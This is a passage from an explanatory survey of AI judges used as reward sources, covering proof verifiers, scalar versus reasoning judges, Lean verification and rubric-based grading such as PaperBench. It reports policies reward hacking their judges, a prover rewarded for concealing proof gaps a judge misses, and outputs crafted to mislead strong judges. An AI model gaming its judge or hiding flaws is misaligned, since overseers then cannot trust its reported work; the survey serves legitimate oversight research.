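On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores matched the experts' as often as before. However, the second judge graded the analyses, and the researchers had trained the first judge to earn high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the first judge learning what the second judge grades highly. Shao and colleagues do not report having people regrade the analyses.

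The second judge is also instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof contains obvious errors, so it can catch false alarms but not missed errors. This does little harm as long as experts supply the scores, because a judge that approves the proof about 12 gets $R_{\text{score}} = 0$ and receives no reward.

### Labels from repeated checks

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and grading by experts took longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the judge's analyses to work from, then automated the labeling:

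1. The judge writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a fault goes through $m$ checks of the kind the second judge performs, and it counts as valid if most of them confirm its objections.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label. If no objection survives, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

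These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures.

Running a weak judge many times makes it much better at finding errors. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each analysis has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about a correct proof, 64 analyses will raise at least one 73% of the time. If the checks on objections dismiss nine in ten false alarms, that figure drops to 12%, which makes it practical to run many analyses.

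But if the model never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 64 analyses will miss it and the proof will get a label of 1. The next round of training will then reward the judge for approving proofs with that flaw. Labels for coding judges can also contain systematic errors, but here the errors come from the judge's own oversights.

### One model writes and judges the proofs

The prover began as a copy of the trained judge, and at first its reward was simply the judge's score. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found faults. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. The prover now writes a proof $Y$ followed by an analysis $Z$, which ends with the prover's own score $s'$. If $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, the reward is

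$$R = R_{\text{format}} \left(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_Z\right), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Suppose the proof leaves out a case and the judge gives it 0.5. If the prover reports the gap and also scores the proof 0.5, then $R_Z = 1$ and the reward is $0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62$. If the prover reports no faults and gives the proof a perfect score, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0.5, but $R_{\text{meta}}$ is still 1 because there is no objection to check. The reward is then $0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50$. The table gives other combinations, assuming that any fault the prover reports is real.

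| Judge's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the judge can spot a fault, admitting it earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it first earns the highest. But $s$ is the judge's opinion, so the formula actually rewards agreement with the judge. If the judge misses a gap and gives the proof $s = 1$, a prover that keeps quiet about the gap earns 1.00, while one that reports it and gives itself 0.5 earns at most $0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88$. The prover's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized," but in this case the prover earns less by being honest.

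Training then alternated between the two roles. From the second round on, the judge started from a model that combined both skills, and each new prover started from the latest judge.

### Contest results in 2025

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses before it revised any proof. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with 8 analyses, preferring those that reported faults. It wrote a revised proof for every pair. It continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

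The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit for another. In the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors in the other, scoring 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. Experts whom the paper does not name graded the model's highest-scoring proofs.

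According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and the model typically identified real faults in its proofs of the others. This is encouraging, but the three contests have only 24 problems in total. Even if all 20 proofs that passed were correct, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The prover also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics on a set of 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because the team's own final judge graded the proofs.

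AI has since moved from contest problems to famous open ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

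### How much breadth did the judge need?

Expert scores alone gave the DeepSeek judge too little supervision, at least if its reasons matter. When Shao and colleagues began to reward sound objections, the judge's scores became no more accurate, so the change had no measured benefit for a developer who wanted only scores. The objections were useful because the prover could use them to revise its proofs and the labeling procedure could check them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewarding good reasons also improved the verdicts. Shao and colleagues did not train a scalar judge on the same proofs, so their work doesn't show how well one would have done.

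The approach gave up the judge's independence from the prover to make the judge more competent. Because the two developed from each other's weights, they probably have the same gaps in knowledge. This matters little in a contest, where people grade the result afterward, but much more in overseeing work that people can't grade. If such a prover worked against its overseers, they would have no separate judge to rely on.

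Merging the prover and the judge into one model may not have been necessary. The researchers did not compare their final model with a setup in which a separate or smaller model did the judging. They had a practical reason to combine the roles, since a prover that can judge can also improve its own proofs, but that doesn't show that a competent judge must be the same model as the prover.

### Checking an objection is easier than finding one

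A narrower judge might still have a role, because confirming a fault can be easier than finding it. To find the error in the proof about 12, a judge has to doubt the right step and think of a counterexample. Once someone has written "this fails for $n = 6$", the judge can check the objection with one multiplication and two divisions. Shao and colleagues report, without giving measurements, that checking objections was easier than finding faults and that models learned it from fewer examples. Splitting the evaluation this way is a form of decomposition. Proposals to give a weak judge a stronger critic also rely on objections being easier to check than to find.

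Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, also found that noticing errors is the hard part. Strong and weak judges accepted almost the same share of correct proofs but varied widely in how many flawed ones they rejected. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks barely helped, because when only one check in ten turned up a flaw, the other nine outvoted it. Rejecting a proof whenever any check found a flaw worked better.

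Dividing the proof worked better still. In the researchers' best method, a model checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, the share of flawed olympiad proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Much of that fall came from mistakes in the human grading, though it looks like the compounding of errors that weakened process judges. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a judge had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor one, and two were nonsense. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A weak judge's objections therefore need checking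 far more than a strong judge's do. The review also suggests that the expert scores Shao and colleagues used as the standard at the start of training may contain errors.

The division helps much more with rejections than with approvals. An overseer can check an objection, so they can accept one even from a judge they don't trust. But when a judge reports no faults, the overseer has nothing comparable to check and has to trust that the judge looked carefully and was able to spot any fault. Wrong approvals are also usually more dangerous for oversight than wrong rejections.

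### Lean, a checker that needs every step

An approval is easier to trust if the prover writes out every step in a form that a simple program can check. Lean is a programming language for such proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to confirm that a proof has no gaps. The kernel is not an AI model, and it can't find a proof or fill in a missing step.

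Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it, which guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers are mathematically guaranteed to reject every invalid argument, as long as set theory itself is sound. The quality of the writing made no difference to the result, and Alpöge himself wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

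The kernel could be this narrow because the prover had done all the work that needed insight. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking it requires no knowledge of prime numbers. Using fixed rules also keeps errors from accumulating across steps. An AI judge that wrongly rejected one line in a million would still make about 17 such errors over a proof of this length.

Even so, the kernel needs protection from the prover. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. It recommends writing the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then compiles the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and passes an inert copy to the checkers. The Lean and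 Mathlib communities used two independent tools to make this kind of comparison for the Riemann hypothesis.

However, no checker can verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. If someone defined "prime" to mean "odd", the kernel would accept a valid proof about odd numbers. This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version more than a year before the proof appeared.

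Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but it does not confirm the written argument.

A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is about whether the right theorem was proved. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which it described as part of another Millennium Prize problem, and a group of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. Under the official problem description, this kind doesn't count unless the proof also establishes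 further properties, such as a minimum mass for the theory's particles. Lean's kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions, but judging whether it is the theorem required for the prize takes someone who understands the physics.

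## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

A judge can do well on a fixed set of examples and still be a bad source of reward, as with the poorly calibrated coding judge that made training collapse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares scalar and reasoning judges as sources of reward on general chatbot requests, which have no test suite or answer key.

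### Judges that imitate a gold judge

The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, meaning that its scores would count as correct. They had it give each of about 164,000 responses a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores.

The scalar judges learned to output the digit alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for a score $\hat{s}$ close to the gold judge's score $s$:

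$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that is 3 points off gets a reward of 0.89, and one that is 9 points off gets 0. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format. Reasoning judges take more compute to train and run, so the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

To measure agreement with the gold judge, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha on 738 responses:

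$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. If these are 1 and 8, alpha is 0.875, or 87.5 on the paper's scale.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge's scores were not used for training, but it scored the policies' responses to 1,000 other requests during the runs. The table gives the main results.

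| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' results, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Scalar, 14B, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
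| Reasoning, 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, weaker than with long reasoning |
| Reasoning, 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

### Similar agreement, opposite results

The 14-billion-parameter scalar judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Yet every policy trained on a scalar judge ended up reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger scalar judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but still fell.

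Liu and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They tested four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest scalar judge, and the policy still hacked the judge every time.

The gold judge's scores for policies trained on the two larger reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained on a scalar judge of the same size, but their scores also declined afterward. When the researchers switched to judges that compare two responses, they again saw hacking with the scalar judge and high scores with the reasoning judge. They tested only one policy and one judge size in this setup, because training took about six times as long.

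A fixed test can easily miss the errors that matter in training. Suppose one ordinary response in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge give it a 9 when it deserves a 1. There is a 48% chance that none of the 738 test responses has this feature. If one did, it would lower the agreement in the example above by only about a point. But each training step included at least 1,024 responses, so the feature would turn up about once per step from the start. The judge would score that response above others to the same request, so training would make the feature more common.

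Fixed tests also misrepresent how the two kinds of judge compare. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 judges without special training and found that the 4-billion-parameter model was about 10 points more accurate when it reasoned first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on the gold judge's scores removed most of the difference in agreement. A developer who looked only at agreement might conclude that the scalar judges had caught up and choose them because they are faster.

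### Rubrics, copied reasoning and longer reasoning

The reasoning judges had seen how the gold judge reached its scores, while the scalar judges had seen only the scores. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their largest scalar judge some of the missing information. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the scalar judge read it both during its own training and when scoring the policies. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above that of the best reasoning judge, but the policies still hacked it.

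Rubrics can help a lot on fixed tests. In Jayarao and colleagues' comparison, a rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter scalar judge's accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to only 87.7%. The training result is therefore strong evidence that a better-informed scalar judge isn't necessarily harder to hack. It is much weaker evidence against decomposition, because the judge had to consider the whole list of criteria and return one score. With decomposition, it would check each criterion separately, as in proposals for grading research.

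Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. The researchers trained two more reasoning judges with reinforcement learning only, so these judges never saw the gold judge's reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, this lowered agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1, but policies trained against it hacked it, much as others had hacked the scalar judges. An untrained reasoning judge of the same size also gave policies only limited improvement.

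The length of the copied reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each level. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Policies hacked the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and scored highest when trained against the judge with the longest. *RRC* (2026), which tests a way of turning judges' rankings into rewards, also reports better training results when reasoning judges use more computation.

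Theory gives some reason to expect this, because a transformer that writes only a brief remark can compute little more than one that writes nothing. However, the judge with short reasoning may have failed for more than one reason, since it also learned from fewer examples (about 125,000) and agreed with the gold judge least.

The successful method trains a smaller judge to copy the reasoning of a stronger model that already grades well. This is a problem for overseeing superhuman work, because someone has to trust the stronger model before training the judge.

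### The gold judge's own errors

The policies trained against reasoning judges got their high scores by learning to write outputs that also misled the gold judge and other strong judges. Both the reasoning judges and the scalar judges therefore failed, but the gold judge's scores showed only the scalar judges' failures.

One plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. An invented example with three kinds of response shows how this would work:

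| Response | Deserved score | Scalar judge | Reasoning judge | Gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bad answer that exploits a flaw of the scalar judge | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that exploits a flaw copied from the gold judge | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

A policy trained on the scalar judge moves toward the second kind of response. Its gold score falls to 1, and the researchers see reward hacking. A policy trained on the reasoning judge moves toward the third kind, and its gold score rises to 9. The two policies would serve users equally badly.

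This would also explain why reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning failed in the same way as the scalar judges. They had flaws of their own, which the gold judge didn't share. But the experiment doesn't prove the explanation, because it can't separate the effect of copying the gold judge's flaws from the effect of copying its skill. The policies may have improved for hundreds of steps before they found the misleading outputs, but without a trustworthy standard nobody can say how much.

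The reasoning judges were still harder to exploit. The policies needed many more steps to do so, and the exploits they found also worked on much larger models. The delay helps if training stops early, but developers would need to know when to stop. All the judges and policies were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how long a policy would take to exploit a frontier judge.

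### Measuring hacking with correct answers

Mathematics problems avoid the difficulty with the gold judge, because researchers can compare the policy's answers with the correct ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school arithmetic problems with rewards from judges that answered only "Yes" or "No". The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a half-billion-parameter policy trained for 150 steps with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column covers the final 50 steps.

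| Judge's parameters | Policy's accuracy | Share of all its answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers. The flat accuracy in the last row of the table is therefore not evidence against the largest judge, although the falls in the other two rows are evidence against the smaller judges.

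Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. This is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' finding that size only delays hacking, although most of Wang's runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps and might have deteriorated later. Size was a poor guide across families, since an OLMo judge was fooled far more than the Qwen judge even though both had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives an even clearer case, in which a model trained on its own judgments of its answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Among three model sizes, the judge that had accepted the fewest wrong answers before training (44%) accepted the most afterward (93%). When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become noticeably more lenient.

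Larger models show the same pattern on harder problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. After the peak, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Policies hacked an even weaker judge faster, and adding a critic slowed the hacking.

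Kenton and colleagues point out that developers can stop training at the peak only if they can detect it. The researchers found it with an answer key, which overseers of superhuman work would not have. For such work, a judge that allows a slightly lower peak but stays reliable afterward may be better.

### Where scalar judges gave better results

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the scalar judges did. But when policies were trained on the judges' choices, the scalar judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the gold judge. Their average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points,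 which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but a worse source of reward. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing 130 Elo points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained with scalar judges.

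The gold judge may again be the reason for the result. It was a scalar judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that part of the scalar judges' advantage could come from preferences they share with the gold judge. In both studies, the best reward came from the kind of judge that reached its verdicts in the same way as the gold judge. If shared flaws inflate gold scores, the two results don't conflict, and neither shows which kind of judge leads to better writing.

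The story experiment gives other reasons for this caution. A different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and picked the scalar judge's policy in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the scalar judge's best policy began with the same line. The experiment also changed the training method along with the type of judge, since the scalar judges learned by imitating verdicts and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning.

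The case for scalar judges is stronger when they are given the correct answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that only decide whether a policy's final answer matches a reference answer, including when the two are written differently. They trained a small reasoning judge for this task. Among answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, training raised the share of correct ones the judge recognized from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after about 450 steps of training a policy with this judge, the judge's rewards diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, which served as the gold judge, and the policy's performance collapsed.

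The average reward from a scalar judge with 3 billion parameters stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues also tested judges directly on misleading answers. One type fooled the trained reasoning judge 35% of the time and the scalar judge 0.2%. They suggest that the policy's text can steer a judge's written reasoning, which a scalar judge doesn't produce. The scalar judge was also twice as large as the reasoning judge and had different training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

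This is the best evidence here for using a narrow judge as a source of reward. The judge's task was narrow as well as its output. It compared two short answers, while the scalar judges that failed had to assess an entire response or solution with nothing to compare it to. This gives some support to decomposition, provided a trustworthy source can supply a reference for each small check.

Across all these studies, whether a judge reasons is a poor predictor of how well it holds up when a model is trained against it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that judges with similar accuracy before training performed differently during it, and that turning on reasoning helped one judge but hurt another.

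### Would a second judge notice?

Developers could keep a second judge out of training and use it to detect hacking, as the gold judge was used in these experiments. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the flaws the policy has learned to exploit. Wang tested for shared flaws by showing a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges.

Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it more often, moving its error rate between 7% and 36% of the way from the original rate to 100%, where it would accept every wrong answer. Some of the answers that had fooled the largest judge were correct, but the scoring program misread them, so the upper end of that range is uncertain.

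If this pattern holds for stronger models, a better judge is harder to hack, but the hacks that succeed are more likely to work on a second judge too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge was enough to reveal that policies had hacked the scalar judges, but the researchers discovered the hacking of the reasoning judges only by reading the outputs themselves. People can do that for ordinary chatbot requests, but not for work they can't evaluate.

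## Grading research by splitting it into small checks

Few people could read a large research project closely enough to catch everything that would mislead a judge, but many could answer a small question about one part. Decomposition relies on this difference, and researchers proposed it years before language models were good enough for anyone to try it.

### Early proposals for splitting the work

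*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A person facing a question that is too hard splits it into easier subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI model and combines the replies. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask separately about cost, usefulness and possible problems. Developers then train the model to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. The model becomes a better assistant, the team can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The method depends on trusting the person, because nothing else defines a good answer.

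On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, models trained by amplification learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the puzzles, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks. The finished model also answers directly, without splitting up the question, and may reach its answers in a completely different way. Amplification therefore trains a broad reasoner and does not keep the judge narrow.

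*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed *recursive reward modeling*, which splits up evaluations. A user trains a model on a simpler task, then uses it to help evaluate a more capable model. To grade an AI-written research paper, for example, the helper would check whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper describes them accurately, and whether it is clear and novel. The user trains each helper with assistance from the previous one, and has to trust each of them. The checks must also cover every aspect of the work, because training can push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction.

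*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organization Ought, argues for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for studies, check each one for relevance, randomization and bias, and summarize those that pass. People can supervise each step without waiting to see whether the advice was right, and the system has no outcome measure to game. But they must trust the argument that these steps, done well, lead to a good answer. Training the whole system on final results would usually improve the result developers measure, but Ought warns that the steps would soon lose their separate meanings.

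In all these proposals, a person splits the work at first, and a model may take over later. Ought puts this most directly: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, reports that evidence on supervising separate steps still comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work often lacks labels for its steps.

### PaperBench's trees of criteria

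*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, splits grading in this way. An AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its experiments from scratch, without the authors' code. The benchmark covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours.

For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a tree-shaped rubric. The top of the tree is the requirement that the replication reproduce the paper's main contributions, and each level below splits this into more specific requirements. The researchers kept splitting until an expert who knew the paper could check each final criterion, or *leaf*, in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 concern whether the code is right, 4,076 whether a particular experiment ran, and only 566 whether the results agree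 with the paper. Before grading, the researchers run the agent's code on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every other node $v$ gets the average score of its children $c$, weighted by their importance $w_c$:

$$s_v = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Suppose a paper reports that pruning a neural network, which means removing some of its connections, speeds up training without lowering accuracy. A small invented tree for it might look like this:

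| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Verdict | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The pruning rule follows the paper (3) | 1 | 1.00 |
| | The unpruned model follows the paper (1) | 1 | |
| Experiments (1) | Both models finished training (1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| | Each experiment ran five times (1) | 0 | |
| Results (2) | The pruned model trains faster (1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| | The pruned model is as accurate (1) | 0 | |

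The replication's score is

$$\frac{2(1.00) + 1(0.50) + 2(0.50)}{2+1+2} = 0.70$$

A leaf's influence on the score is the product of the weight shares along its path to the top. The pruning rule has three quarters of the weight in a branch that has two fifths of the total, so a wrong verdict on it would change the score by 30 points, compared with 10 for a wrong verdict on the unpruned model.

### How accurately the judge graded the leaves

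For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the criterion, some earlier criteria and the most relevant files. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a score of 1 or 0, so only its verdict is narrow.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge on attempts to replicate five papers, using leaves they had graded by hand. The table shows how several models did as the judge. The F1 score balances the share of the judge's passes that are correct and the share of deserving leaves that it passes.

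| Judge | Accuracy | F1, code | F1, execution | F1, results | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

An expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. The judges did best at comparing results with the paper and worst at deciding whether code was correct, which usually requires more understanding.

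The most encouraging result for decomposition is that o3-mini could barely replicate research itself but could still grade replications, given a tree that experts had written. As an agent, it achieved an average replication score of only 2.6%, compared with 13.2% for o1 and 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test. Yet it graded almost as accurately as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. These scores somewhat overstate the gap between its ability to do the work and its ability to grade it, because its low score as an agent came partly from stopping early and struggling with tools.

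The experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the tree, since no judge graded whole attempts without one. In a small related test, the researchers merged everything below a certain depth into larger criteria. For one attempt, merging everything below the third level reduced the cost of grading to a tenth and hardly changed the score. They also saw cases where merging worked badly. They expect more reliable judges to need less splitting. All these models are now old, so a current judge might do well with a much smaller tree.

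### What the average hides

Averaging makes the final score less sensitive to single mistakes than a process judge's verdict, which one false alarm can make wrong. PaperBench's trees have 416 leaves on average. If all the leaves count equally and the judge gets 83% of them right, with independent errors, random error typically moves the total by only about 2 points. The errors also pull scores toward the middle, so a replication that deserves 20% would get about 30% and one that deserves 80% would get about 70%, but their order would stay the same.

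Errors that all favor the agent would not cancel out. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on work designed to fool it, and they say they can't rule out loopholes in the trees.

A replication can also get a decent average score when it fails to reproduce the main finding. The invented replication got 70% even though it contradicted the claim that pruning leaves accuracy unchanged. When the researchers prevented o1 from stopping early, it scored 24.4% overall without earning any credit for matching results. Averaging is reasonable for measuring an agent's progress, but an overseer deciding whether to rely on a piece of research would need to make some leaves mandatory, and whoever writes the tree would have to know which ones.

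Scores also depend on which leaves are graded. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code and ignores the leaves about execution and results. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was 0.48, so the code-only score explains only about a quarter of the variation in the full score.

### Whether rubrics let small judges match large ones

Rubrics are now used well beyond replication. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use as rewards for tasks with no answer key and in mathematics, where they can penalize bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

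Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics reduce the need for a large judge. The tasks were medical and science questions, which are much smaller than research projects. A language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. For a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one criterion requires a particular dose of bicarbonate over the first four hours, and another penalizes answers that don't mention the risk of correcting the acidity too quickly. The judge then rated each answer from 1 to 10. It was told to give only the rating, so it worked as a scalar judge.

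In one test, the judges rated 3,027 medical answers that clinicians had approved, along with versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size to prefer the better version, and the smaller judges gained most. The researchers also trained policies with different judges, with these results on medical questions:

| Judge used in training | Policy's score without rubrics | Policy's score with rubrics |
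|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

With rubrics, the smallest judge produced a better policy than any judge without them. But rubrics barely helped the 14-billion-parameter judge, and with rubrics the smallest Qwen judge beat both larger ones, so some of these differences are probably noise. Training also lasted only 300 steps, and in Liu and colleagues' longer runs, policies eventually hacked a scalar judge that had rubrics.

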